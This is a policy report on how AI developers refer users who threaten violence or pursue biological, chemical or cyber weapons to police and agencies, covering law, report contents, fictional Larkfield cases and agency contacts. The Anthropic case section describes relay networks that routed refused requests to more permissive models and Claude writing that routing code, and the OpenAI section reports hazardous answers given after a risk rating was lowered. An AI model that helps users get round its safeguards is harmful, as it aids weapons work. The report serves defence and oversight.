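OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their emergency-disclosure rules mainly for police who ask for data. OpenAI must believe that the data is necessary to prevent the harm, while Anthropic requires only that prompt disclosure may avert it. An agency asking OpenAI for data must also specify which records it wants, what period they cover and how they would help. When an agency wants data about a business customer, Anthropic generally refers the agency to that customer first.

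Emergency requests are rare, but OpenAI is receiving more of them. It received one in July to December 2024, 10 in the same months of 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026. It disclosed data in response to the 2024 request but to only one of the 10 in 2025, a far lower rate than for warrants and subpoenas. OpenAI didn't explain why it disclosed no data for the other nine. The requests could have been weak, its standard could have been strict, or it could have been unable to find the accounts. Its summary page doesn't show how many of the 28 requests led to disclosure. Anthropic received no emergency requests in July to December 2025.

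Emergency requests come from the police, unlike referrals, which the developer makes. OpenAI made over seven times as many referrals in July to September 2026 as it had received emergency requests in the previous six months. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts and 15,079 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, but no count of referrals for violence or weapons.

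### European and Canadian law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful basis for anything it does with personal data, and two of the bases in Article 6 can apply to a referral. The company may disclose data to protect someone's "vital interests", which in practice means their life. It may also disclose data to pursue its own or another party's legitimate interests, unless the user's interests and rights outweigh them. The regulation's preamble treats reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities as a legitimate interest.

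This second basis does not require an emergency, so it fits a months-long weapons project better than the US exception does. The company must still weigh the user's interests and send no more than it needs to. It also faces stricter rules for sensitive information such as health, religion and political opinions, which people often discuss with chatbots. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists preventing "harm to you or others" among its reasons for using personal data. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, also imposes a duty to report some threats to life.

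The United Kingdom kept both bases when it left the EU. In 2025 Parliament added a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing crime and responding to emergencies. A company that relies on one of these must still show that the disclosure is necessary, but it no longer has to weigh its interests against the user's.

Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, has two useful exceptions. The one Van Dort cited, section 7(3)(e), allows disclosure to someone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company must then inform the person whose data it disclosed, in writing and without delay, which could tip off a suspect before the police reach him.

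Section 7(3)(d) lets a company give information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. It also covers information that the company suspects relates to national security. Of the laws discussed here, it is the clearest fit for a suspected weapons project because it requires neither an emergency nor written notice to the suspect.

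### When the user, the company and the police are in different countries

Suppose a user in Canada asks ChatGPT to help plan an attack on someone in Germany. German police can best protect the victim, and Canadian police can best find the user. Under OpenAI's policy, an Irish company serves users who live in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and a US company serves most others, so the US company probably holds this user's data. It must comply with the Stored Communications Act, and Canadian privacy law may also apply.

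The US emergency exception allows disclosure of content to a "governmental entity", which section 2711 of the Act defines as a US federal, state or local agency. The safest course under US law is therefore to give the messages to the FBI and ask it to alert Canada and Germany. Reports about users in Brazil and South Korea went through the FBI in this way. OpenAI could give the user's account records directly to the Canadian police, because the ban on disclosing records covers only disclosures to US agencies.

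Going through the FBI can take time. In the South Korean case, eight days passed between the threat and the search, though the public accounts don't show how much of that time the hand-over took. A developer could therefore send foreign police the user's name and location immediately and tell them that the FBI has the messages.

If the user lived in Germany instead, the Irish company would probably hold the data and would need a legal basis under the GDPR to disclose it. If it sent the data to police outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on international transfers would also apply, with exceptions for vital interests and important public interests. A developer can work out these combinations in advance for the countries where it has the most users, so that staff don't have to research them during an emergency.

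### What to put in the report

In place of a standard form, a developer can borrow from the list of details that OpenAI requires when the police make an emergency request, since an officer receiving a referral needs much the same information. The report should open with who is in danger, where and when, and then cover:

- The user's identity and location, with the source of each detail. A billing address that a bank has checked is better evidence than a name the user typed. An internet address usually gives only a rough area, and it can mislead if the user hides behind a relay service.
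- The key messages in the user's exact words, with times, time zones and the chatbot's replies. Leaving out the replies invites the complaint that the Brazilian farmer's lawyer made.
- The reviewers' reasoning and confidence, including anything that counts against the threat. They should also record whether they checked that the user was not a swatter posing as someone else.
- A description of what the company has withheld, so that investigators know what they could seek with a warrant.
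- The evidence that the company has preserved, and for how long. The company has to save these records on its own initiative.
- A named person whom the police can call at any hour, and the case number that identifies the account.

### A worked example

The people, places and company in this example are fictional. Larkfield AI runs a chatbot. On a Thursday evening its system flags a conversation by a man who has used the service for 14 months. Two reviewers read it, look at his recent activity and send this report to the local sheriff:

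> This is an emergency referral to the Harlow County Sheriff's Office, sent on Thursday 14 May at 9:40 p.m. local time (case 0417). We believe that a user may attack staff at the Brightwater parcel depot in Harlow at 6 a.m. tomorrow. He gives his name as Martin Kell. His billing address is 18 Orchard Street, Harlow, which his card issuer confirmed in March. We have not verified his phone number, 555-0178. He last connected at 9:02 p.m. from an internet address in the Harlow area, but we cannot tell which building he was in. At 8:47 p.m. he wrote that he would be "at the gate at six when they change over" and named a supervisor, Paul Denning. The chatbot urged him to call a crisis line. At 8:55 he replied that he had loaded his shotgun and did not expect to come home. We attach both sides of the conversation from 8:31 to 9:02. We take this seriously because he named a place, a time and a person,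 and has complained since April that Denning dismissed him. We do not know whether he owns a gun. In February he wrote a crime story with our chatbot, but it did not involve the depot or Denning. His billing details and writing style have been consistent for 14 months, so we think an impostor is unlikely. We have moderate confidence that he intends an attack. We have withheld his other conversations, some of which concern his health and family. We have saved the whole account and will keep it until 12 August. We suspended it at 9:30 p.m., so he may realise that we have read his messages. Priya Raman, duty investigator, is available at any hour on 555-0142.

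The report is short enough to read in two minutes. The reviewers had to decide what the sheriff needed that night, and the table gives their reasons.

| Material in the account | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of Thursday's conversation | Sent | It contains the threat, and the replies show what prompted each message |
| His remark that he did not expect to come home | Sent | Officers should know that he may be suicidal before they approach him |
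| Months of messages about treatment for depression | Withheld | They are sensitive and would add little to that warning |
| The crime story from February | Mentioned but not attached | It is a reason for doubt, but the full text would not help officers tonight |
| His sister's name and address | Withheld | She has no part in the threat |
| His full card number | Withheld | The billing address is enough to find him |
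| The automated system's risk score | Withheld | An officer could mistake it for the probability of an attack |

The decision about his sister could change within the hour. If deputies find nobody at Orchard Street, her address might be the best clue to where he has gone. The sheriff could then call Raman, and Larkfield could disclose the address under the same emergency exception because it would then relate to the danger. Once the danger has passed, investigators would need a warrant to get the remaining conversations.

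If Kell had no date in mind and had only begun asking about guns, Larkfield would find it harder to justify sending the messages. In a case involving biological weapons, the reviewers would also have to keep hazardous technical detail out of an ordinary report.

Larkfield's reviewers should keep working on the case after they send the report. If they find at 10:15 that Kell had pasted Thursday's messages from a screenplay, they need to phone the sheriff immediately, because deputies may already be on their way to Kell's house.

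## Where to send a suspected biological or chemical weapons case

Few local police officers could judge whether a conversation about a toxin describes a workable plan. A developer with a suspected biological or chemical weapons case needs to report it to an agency that employs scientists, has the power to investigate and can store dangerous information safely. In the United States, that is usually the FBI. If a user seems about to poison someone, the developer should also call the local police, because they can reach the victim soonest.

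### The FBI's weapons coordinators

The FBI leads the federal response to threats from weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page explained in December 2022 that the legal definition covers any weapon that contains a biological agent or toxin, and any weapon designed to kill or seriously injure people with poisonous chemicals. Despite the name, a weapon doesn't have to be capable of killing many people to meet this definition.

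Each of the FBI's 56 field offices has a WMD coordinator, a special agent who is the office's expert on these weapons and builds contacts with companies so that the FBI hears of threats early. According to slides from the FBI (2022), the bureau has another 300 assistant coordinators and calls this outreach setting up "tripwires". A tripwire might be a chemical supplier whose staff know what a suspicious order looks like and whom to call about it. An AI developer can ask its nearest coordinator for the same arrangement.

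In 2022 the FBI also ran a phone line, 855-TELL-FBI, for reports of suspicious activity involving chemical, biological or radiological materials. A developer should check that the number still works before including it in a procedure.

The FBI has probably reorganized its headquarters since then. The coordinators used to work with a WMD Directorate, which the FBI set up in 2006 and placed in its National Security Branch. In its budget request of March 2026, the FBI (2026) named four units in that branch, but not the directorate. The request still includes a "Weapons of Mass Destruction Program" under counterterrorism and counterintelligence, so the work continues even if the directorate is no longer a separate unit. A coordinator in a field office is therefore a safer contact than an old headquarters address.

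A coordinator may also have less help than before. Tucker and Durkin Richer (2026) reported in *U.S. faces elevated terrorism threats amid cuts at FBI and DOJ* that the FBI and the Department of Justice had lost experienced staff. In its budget request, the FBI asked for about $312 million more to fight violent crime, but its list of increases has no entry for the weapons programme.

The FBI may not keep small poisoning cases. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bond v. United States* that the federal ban on chemical weapons did not cover a woman who had used chemicals to try to hurt her husband's lover. If a user talks about poisoning one relative, the developer should tell both the coordinator and the local police, and let them decide who leads.

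### Other agencies

Several other bodies can help with part of a case. The table compares what they can do.

| Recipient | What it can do with a report | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| US health department (HHS) | Check whether a laboratory may hold a dangerous pathogen, and prepare a medical response | Usually through the FBI, when a case involves a laboratory or a possible release |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Warn and prepare state and local agencies | After the FBI, if a threat could affect the public |
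| Bureau of Industry and Security, US Commerce Department | Investigate breaches of export controls | When a user tries to move controlled materials or equipment across borders |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US Commerce Department | Test a model and judge how dangerous its answers are | When the model has given a hazardous answer |
| UK Counter Terrorism Policing | Investigate, search and arrest | When the user or the target is in the UK |
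| UK AI Security Institute | Test a model and advise the UK government | When the model has given a hazardous answer |
| Europol | Match a report against its data and pass it to national police | When a case crosses European borders or the country is unclear |
| National police elsewhere in Europe | Investigate, search and arrest | When the user's country is known |

CAISI is industry's main contact in the US government for testing AI models, and its British counterpart does similar research. Neither institute can search a house or arrest anyone, so they are the wrong place to report a suspicious user. A developer's staff may be tempted to report one there because both institutes study biological and chemical risks and the developer may already know people at them. The institutes can help when a model has given someone an answer it should have refused. One conversation can therefore lead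 to two reports, one to the police about the user and one to an institute about the model, though the institute does not need the user's name.

The Department of Homeland Security is a less certain contact. In 2025 the administration proposed breaking up the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office and dividing its work among other parts of the department. A developer with a contact there should confirm that the person still has the job.

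In Britain, Counter Terrorism Policing takes reports from the public online and through a confidential phone line, and 999 is the number for immediate danger. Europol directs the public to their national police, but since 2022 EU law has allowed it to receive personal data directly from companies and identify which countries should receive it. Europol cannot arrest anyone. A US developer will usually still have to send the user's messages through the FBI, which has 63 legal attaché offices abroad that deal with foreign police.

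### How DNA-synthesis firms report suspicious orders

Firms that make DNA and RNA to order have worked on a similar problem for longer than AI developers. Almost all their customers are legitimate, but a few might order genetic material that could help them build a dangerous pathogen. HHS first issued guidance on screening orders in 2010. In October 2023 it replaced this with the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, written by ASPR, its office for emergency preparedness.

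Under this approach, a firm compares each order with "sequences of concern", which are genetic sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. The 2010 guidance asked firms to look for matches of at least 200 base pairs, the units of double-stranded DNA. The 2023 guidance recommends checking stretches as short as 50 units, which makes it harder to hide a dangerous sequence by ordering it in pieces.

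In 2024 the White House added a stronger framework. Recipients of federal research money could buy only from firms that followed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) listed six obligations for these firms. They had to declare that they followed the framework, either on a public website or to both the federally funded customer and its funding agency. They also had to screen orders, check customers, keep records, protect their information systems, and report "potentially illegitimate" orders involving sequences of concern. The framework directed those reports to the FBI and the Commerce Department.

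A firm reports an order when it can't satisfy itself that the order is legitimate. It doesn't have to believe that the customer plans an attack, let alone that one is close, so the threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI uses for violence. The firm can also hold the order while it checks, whereas a chatbot may have answered a question before any person reads it.

The framework also addressed out-of-date contact details, which can make a reporting system fail. Firms had to renew their declaration by 1 January each year, or sooner if their point of contact changed, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide for providers.

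The framework's legal status is now uncertain because President Trump ordered agencies on 5 May 2025 to revise or replace it. ASPR says on its page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* that it will post the new version once it is available. Under the 2024 text, the definition of a sequence of concern was due to widen on 13 October 2026 to include dangerous sequences from organisms that the government does not regulate. Firms can still follow the 2023 guidance, but it is only a recommendation. GEN (2026), a biotechnology news outlet, reported that an open letter on 3 June 2026 asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The letter's supporters included the chief executives of major AI labs.

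Britain's Poisons Act 1972 already requires suppliers and online marketplaces to report, within 24 hours, suspicious transactions involving listed poisons and ingredients for explosives.

AI developers can report to the same recipients as DNA synthesis firms and copy their customer checks. The firms' screening is harder to copy because it compares each order with a list of known sequences. No such list exists for conversations, and a student and a poisoner may ask the same question.

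### OpenAI's poison and bioweapon cases

On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make biological weapons or poisons since OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, according to *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal's story. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) noted that no federal law required OpenAI to report them.

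Some users received detailed answers that, according to OpenAI employees, a high-school biology student could have followed. Outside experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, and that it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. If it followed that policy, it decided that none of the hundreds qualified. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's reply.

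*챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026), a Korean article on the Journal's findings, reports that one user who asked about making a toxic substance also said it could be used to harm family members. Nobody has established whether the people asking were preparing a crime or testing how the chatbot would respond. OpenAI hasn't said how many of them received a dangerous answer.

Because of these gaps, it would be wrong to count hundreds of missed plots. Many of the users may have been curious or writing fiction, and some may have been researchers checking the chatbot's safeguards. But the published facts give little reason to dismiss the remark about the family. The user described a weapon and a group of possible victims, and OpenAI could not have known from the chat alone that it was a test. The police could have discreetly checked on the family with little effort.

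The Decoder's summary also described a dispute over refusals. In summer 2025, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, but lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often because they might block health researchers. That concern is reasonable, but a model that answers biology questions more freely leaves more work to the staff who review flagged conversations, so the company needs a better way to refer the worst cases.

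### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives five examples of harder cases, in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All of the scientists were in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. The company withheld the names of their countries and institutions, and it did not accuse any of them of intending harm.

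| Case | Research | Signs of concealment | How far Claude helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A platform hid the researchers' location and the content of their requests | Safeguards blocked the original requests, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| 2 | Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | A rented US server and a private email account | Weeks of help, but only from Anthropic's weaker models |
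| 3 | A grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | A reseller gave more than a dozen customers access through one account | A full draft in about an hour |
| 4 | A catalogue of venom molecules, with software to improve them | Access from an unsupported region | Largely unrestricted |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The researcher told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in progress reports | Largely unrestricted |

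Anthropic says that it shared its findings in the first case with government authorities, which it doesn't name. For the other four, it describes banning the accounts but mentions no referral. The introduction to Anthropic's full report says that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so it may have referred some of these four as well.

The first case is also the best evidence that a ban achieves little against an organised group. It began in May 2026, when Claude's safeguards blocked the grant application. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models through US infrastructure. Its developers had built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude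 would refuse them.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and warned the other AI labs affected. The operator regained access within days, and the virus research continued. Within weeks, the operator's developers were using new consumer accounts under new identities, and Claude wrote much of the code that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

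The platform used a service with zero data retention, which made a referral harder because the provider keeps no copy of the messages. A developer that stores nothing may be able to tell the FBI that something looked wrong, but it will have little record of what the user wrote. Developers that offer this kind of service to customers doing advanced biology should decide beforehand what evidence they will keep.

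Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. Referring every project with a state connection would therefore have sent the authorities mostly harmless work.

### Why "imminent and credible" fits badly

OpenAI's test for violence is whether a risk of harm is both "imminent and credible". Someone who plans a shooting can often carry it out as soon as he has a gun, but a biological weapons project may take months or years, and for most of that time the group will not have a usable weapon. A developer that waits until the harm is imminent may lose its best chance to report, because by then the group may be able to finish the work without the chatbot.

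Credibility is also difficult to judge, because intent and ability often show up in different people. A novice who says he wants to kill thousands may be unable to do it, while someone who may have the skill, such as a trained virologist, will probably give no sign of wanting to. Anthropic argues that openly stated malice often suggests an unsophisticated user, and that more capable users make their requests look beneficial. A threshold that depends on what users admit will therefore catch mainly the least capable. Their lack of skill is less reassuring now that chatbots can supply some of the missing expertise.

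Even a full transcript may not show whether dual-use research is meant for a weapon. The third case in Anthropic's report involved deleting a gene to make a virus weaker. This could help someone develop a vaccine, but the same knowledge could also help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. The difference lies in the purpose of the work, which the researcher may not know. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

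Foreign state programmes create another difficulty. Police use imminent danger as a test because they can send officers to prevent it, but the FBI cannot search a military laboratory in another country. Even when no attack is close, a report may still help intelligence agencies understand the programme or help officials stop a shipment.

Reviewers would do better to judge how far the user has progressed. They could look for a stated wish to hurt people, attempts to obtain materials or equipment, and signs that the user is hiding their identity or the purpose of the work. They should also consider whether the chatbot has already given an answer that would help the user. Someone who moves from general questions to buying equipment is more worrying than before, even if they never mention a date for an attack.

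### How low the threshold should be

The main argument for a lower threshold is that a biological attack could kill far more people than a shooting. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads national security policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks, warned that AI could help an individual with some knowledge of biology prepare an attack, or help a terrorist group with trained staff work out why its earlier attempts had failed.

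In the formula for violent threats, the cut-off for reporting depends on how *B*, the good of referring someone planning an attack, compares with *H*, the harm of referring someone harmless. If *B* is 9,999 times as large as *H* for a biological attack, the company should report anyone who is more than 0.01% likely to be planning one.

Now suppose the company has 300 suspicious users, one of whom is an attacker. If reviewers can't tell them apart, each has about a 0.3% chance of being the attacker, and reporting all 300 is the better choice under the formula. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a company might reasonably refer biological cases that it would dismiss if they involved a gun.

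But *H* varies from person to person. A curious teenager might get an awkward visit from an agent. A working scientist could lose a visa, a grant or access to a laboratory, and could remain under suspicion for years. If a mistaken report does 100 times as much harm to a scientist, the cut-off rises from 0.01% to about 1%, and a 0.3% chance no longer justifies a report.

The investigation into the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, illustrates why it is a mistake to suspect someone because of their expertise or rule them out because they have a respectable job. The FBI publicly treated Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, as a person of interest. He was innocent, and the government later paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. He died before prosecutors could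 charge him, and some scientists still question the evidence.

Frequent reports on scientists could also make AI less useful for medicine. Researchers who expect the FBI to question them may avoid asking about dangerous diseases, or switch to models that nobody monitors. Anthropic said that identifying the scientists in its cases could expose them to harm. A leaked referral could also expose scientists to harm.

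A developer can reduce these harms by checking a scientist's identity before making a report. Anthropic concluded that the safest way to offer advanced biology help is through trusted-access programmes, which limit it to users the company has verified as legitimate. If a user claims to work at a university, the company can suspend the sensitive features and ask for proof, which a researcher with an ordinary project can usually provide. If the user disappears and returns under another name, the company has a much stronger case for a referral.

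The company can also describe the case to a WMD coordinator and ask for advice before naming anyone. The coordinator might know that the work is routine, or that several other companies have described the same pattern. The description must leave out anything that identifies the user unless the company has a legal basis for disclosing it.

### Keeping hazardous detail out of email and tip forms

Police dealing with a threat of violence need both sides of the conversation, but in a biological or chemical weapons case the chatbot's replies may contain working instructions. If a reviewer emails them, copies will remain in at least two mailboxes and perhaps in backups. A public tip form is no better, because general intake staff may read the entry and forward it to several offices.

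The developer should therefore split its report. In the first part, it tells the agency who the user is, where they are, what they said they wanted to do and how far they seem to have got. It also includes the general type of weapon and a specialist's view of how serious the AI's answers are, but leaves out ingredients, quantities, methods and genetic sequences. The second part is the original conversation, which the developer holds back until a specialist at the agency explains how to send it.

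The agency could send someone to read the material at the company's office or collect an encrypted drive in person. Encrypting an email attachment protects the file in transit, but the sender cannot control what happens to it once someone opens it. If the recipient is in another country, a lawyer should check export rules before the company shares the material, since these rules can cover technical information as well as goods.

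The company should take similar care internally. It should limit the file to a few named people and record who opens it. Staff shouldn't put the text in group chats or ordinary case-tracking software, or paste it into another AI tool for a summary. They should keep the original unchanged, because investigators may need it as evidence. A shortened version is enough for the executive who approves the referral.

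Most reviewers cannot tell how dangerous a scientific answer is, so a developer should have a biologist and a chemist on call. Without their help, a report may be too vague for an agent to judge how urgent it is. A specialist can write that an answer "would save a novice several weeks" without explaining how.

Here is how Larkfield AI, the fictional company that reported the parcel-depot threat, might open a poisoning case. A member of staff phones the FBI field office and reads this out:

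> This is Larkfield AI, case 0588. We need to speak to your weapons of mass destruction coordinator about a user who appears to live in Harlow. At 2:15 this afternoon he asked our chatbot how to make a poison, and wrote that he wanted to give it to his stepfather, who lives with him. He has not said he has any materials. Our chemist thinks one of the chatbot's replies could help him. We left that reply out of our written report. How do you want to receive it? The county sheriff has the user's name and address and knows that the stepfather may be in danger. You can reach Priya Raman at any hour on 555-0142.

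The caller gives no information that would help a poisoner. The caller also tells the coordinator that the sheriff is involved, so that neither agency arrives at the house unaware of the other.

### Four fictional cases

The table applies this approach to four users whom Larkfield's system might flag.

| Case | What reviewers find | Decision | Recipient | What to send first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
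| Curious novice | After watching a documentary, a student asks why a toxin is so deadly and how people make it. The chatbot refuses and he changes the subject | Do not refer. Keep a brief note in case he returns to the topic | None | Nothing |
| Stated intent | A man asks how to make a poison and says that he wants to kill his stepfather | Refer immediately | Local police and the FBI's WMD coordinator | His identity and location, the threat in his own words, and a general description of the poison |
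| Credentialed researcher hiding identity | A user with expert knowledge asks for help altering a virus, connects through a relay and refuses to name a laboratory | Suspend sensitive features, ask for proof of identity and seek advice. Refer if the user evades the checks or the evidence worsens | The FBI's WMD coordinator | A description of the pattern, with nothing that identifies the user |
| State programme | Dozens of linked accounts do virus research for a foreign military institute and return after bans | Refer the operation and warn other AI developers | The FBI, for both its weapons and counterintelligence staff | How the network operates, which institute it serves and what kind of research it does |

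The student's question sounds alarming on its own, but he gave no sign of wanting to hurt anyone and dropped the subject. The decision would change if he came back a week later asking where to buy the materials. Larkfield should keep enough of a record for the next reviewer to connect the two questions.

The second case is the only one that clearly justifies sending the user's words immediately. Larkfield may not know whether the man is serious, but the man's stepfather lives in the same house, and a poisoning could happen before anyone obtained a warrant. The man would need little expertise to harm one person. If he lived in Leeds, Larkfield could give British police his name and location directly while asking the FBI to pass on his messages.

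The researcher is the hardest to judge. Someone may use a relay because their government censors the internet, or because the developer does not serve their country. Refusing to name a laboratory is more suspicious, though a scientist with an unpublished idea may fear that a competitor will steal it. Larkfield should give the user a fair chance to explain, but it should keep the sensitive features off while it waits and set a deadline for deciding whether to refer the case.

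For the state programme, Larkfield should report the network before it considers naming individual scientists. Some of them may know little about the programme's purpose, and the FBI probably couldn't arrest them. The useful information is how the accounts connect, who pays for them and what the institute wants to learn. The recipient may be short of staff in this case too. Lucas (2026) reported in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* that the bureau's focus on violent crime and immigration had depleted its counterintelligence squads.

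Larkfield must also decide when to ban the accounts. An immediate ban stops the model from helping the operators but alerts them that someone has noticed them, and those in Anthropic's first case returned within days. The FBI might prefer to have the evidence before the operators change their methods. Larkfield can preserve the records and make the referral first, then close the accounts a few hours later. It shouldn't leave the accounts open for weeks to help an investigation, because Claude's work for the returning operators shows how much a model can do for such a group in that time.

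## Where to send a cyberattack case

A report about a suspected biological weapon mainly helps investigators, but a report about a cyberattack can also help the company the attacker has broken into, the firm that hosts his servers and the maker of the software he is exploiting. Much of what these organisations need is easy to share, because they can block an attacker's server without reading anything he wrote to a chatbot.

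Each recipient needs a different part of the case. Police want to know who the attacker is, while a network's defenders want the indicators of compromise and may not care about the attacker's name.

### The FBI, CISA and the NSA

A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, divided federal work on serious cyber incidents. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the intelligence agencies work out what the attacker is trying to do.

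The FBI can obtain warrants, seize servers and arrest people. It takes complaints online through its Internet Crime Complaint Center, but a developer that sees an intrusion in progress should phone the nearest FBI field office. Staff should also save the centre's real web address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a website that impersonated the centre and was linked to scammers who used ChatGPT while posing as lawyers and US law enforcement.

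CISA publishes alerts, contacts organisations at risk, and helps federal agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure defend themselves, but it has no power to arrest anyone.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and helps protect military systems and defence contractors. It can compare an attacker's methods with what it knows about a foreign government's hackers, which a developer cannot do. A developer may hear little about what the NSA does with a report.

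Under the directive, the agency that first learns of an incident must inform the others, so a developer shouldn't spend hours looking for the ideal recipient. But the developer shouldn't rely on the agencies to pass the report on. At a hearing in December 2025, Representative Morgan Luttrell complained that the departments responsible for protecting communications networks "hand the football off", and that he could not find anyone in charge (House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026)). A developer can contact both the FBI and CISA, give them the same case number, and tell each that the other has the report.

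CISA's workforce shrank by roughly a third in 2025, and the FBI has also lost staff. A developer should therefore test its contacts regularly and have a second person to contact at each agency.

### Contacts in other countries

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The NCSC helps victims of serious attacks and publishes warnings, while the National Crime Agency and the police investigate attacks. A developer with a British suspect and a British victim may need to contact both the NCSC and the police.

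Most countries also have a national response team, often called a CERT or CSIRT, which receives reports of attacks and contacts the affected organisations. These teams know each other through an international forum called FIRST, and EU members have their own network. They are especially useful when an attacker has many targets in one country. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator who scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. Ukraine's response team could reach all of them, while a developer would struggle to find a trustworthy contact at each one.

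| Recipient | What it does with a report | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates, seizes servers, arrests | Any serious attack with a link to the US |
| CISA | Warns other organisations and helps victims | When indicators could protect others, or a target runs critical infrastructure |
| NSA | Adds the report to foreign intelligence and advises defence contractors | When a foreign state seems responsible |
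| UK NCSC | Helps British victims and issues warnings | When a target is in the UK |
| National response team | Contacts organisations in its country | When targets are abroad |
| Other AI developers, hosting firms and security companies | Block accounts, servers and malicious files | When the attacker also uses their services |
| Maker of the affected product | Fixes the flaw | When the attacker has found a flaw that the maker may not know about |

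### What the 2015 information-sharing law protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to let companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and with one another (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). People often call the law "CISA 2015", which can be confused with the agency CISA.

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", a broader term than indicators of compromise. It means information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as:

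- signs that someone is scanning a network to prepare an attack
- a security flaw, or a method of exploiting one
- the servers an attacker uses to control infected computers
- the harm an attack has caused, including a description of the stolen data

An attacker's server addresses and the signature of a malicious file he wrote with a chatbot would normally qualify. A short extract from his prompts might qualify if it shows how the attack works, but his whole conversation history would not. His name and billing address might not qualify, because defenders can usually recognise the attack without them.

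The Act permits this sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides the Stored Communications Act for information that qualifies. The developer still needs one of the Stored Communications Act's exceptions to share anything else. The emergency exception applies if, for example, an attack on a hospital endangers patients. In an ordinary data theft, the developer may have to give the FBI the indicators, save the account records, and wait for a subpoena or warrant before identifying the user.

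Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove, by hand or with software, any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In a fraudulent email, for example, the company can keep the attacker's address and the malicious link but should normally remove the name of the employee who received it.

A company that follows the rules is protected from lawsuits over sharing information. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) notes that the Act also provides antitrust protection, which matters when competing AI developers exchange information. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the shared information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests and that sharing it does not waive legal privilege.

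A company that shares threat indicators with the federal government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's system, which CISA runs. If it sends the indicators to the FBI first, it is still allowed to share them but may not have that protection. It can avoid this problem by sending them through CISA's system at the same time as it calls the FBI.

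The Act also does not authorise sharing with foreign governments, so it does not cover a report to the NCSC or Ukraine's response team. A US developer can still give them account records, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, and pass on any messages through the FBI.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Date | Event |
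|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ends and the Act lapses |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It lapses again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs an extension to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moves the expiry to 11 December 2026 |

On 5 December 2026 the Act was six days from expiring. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

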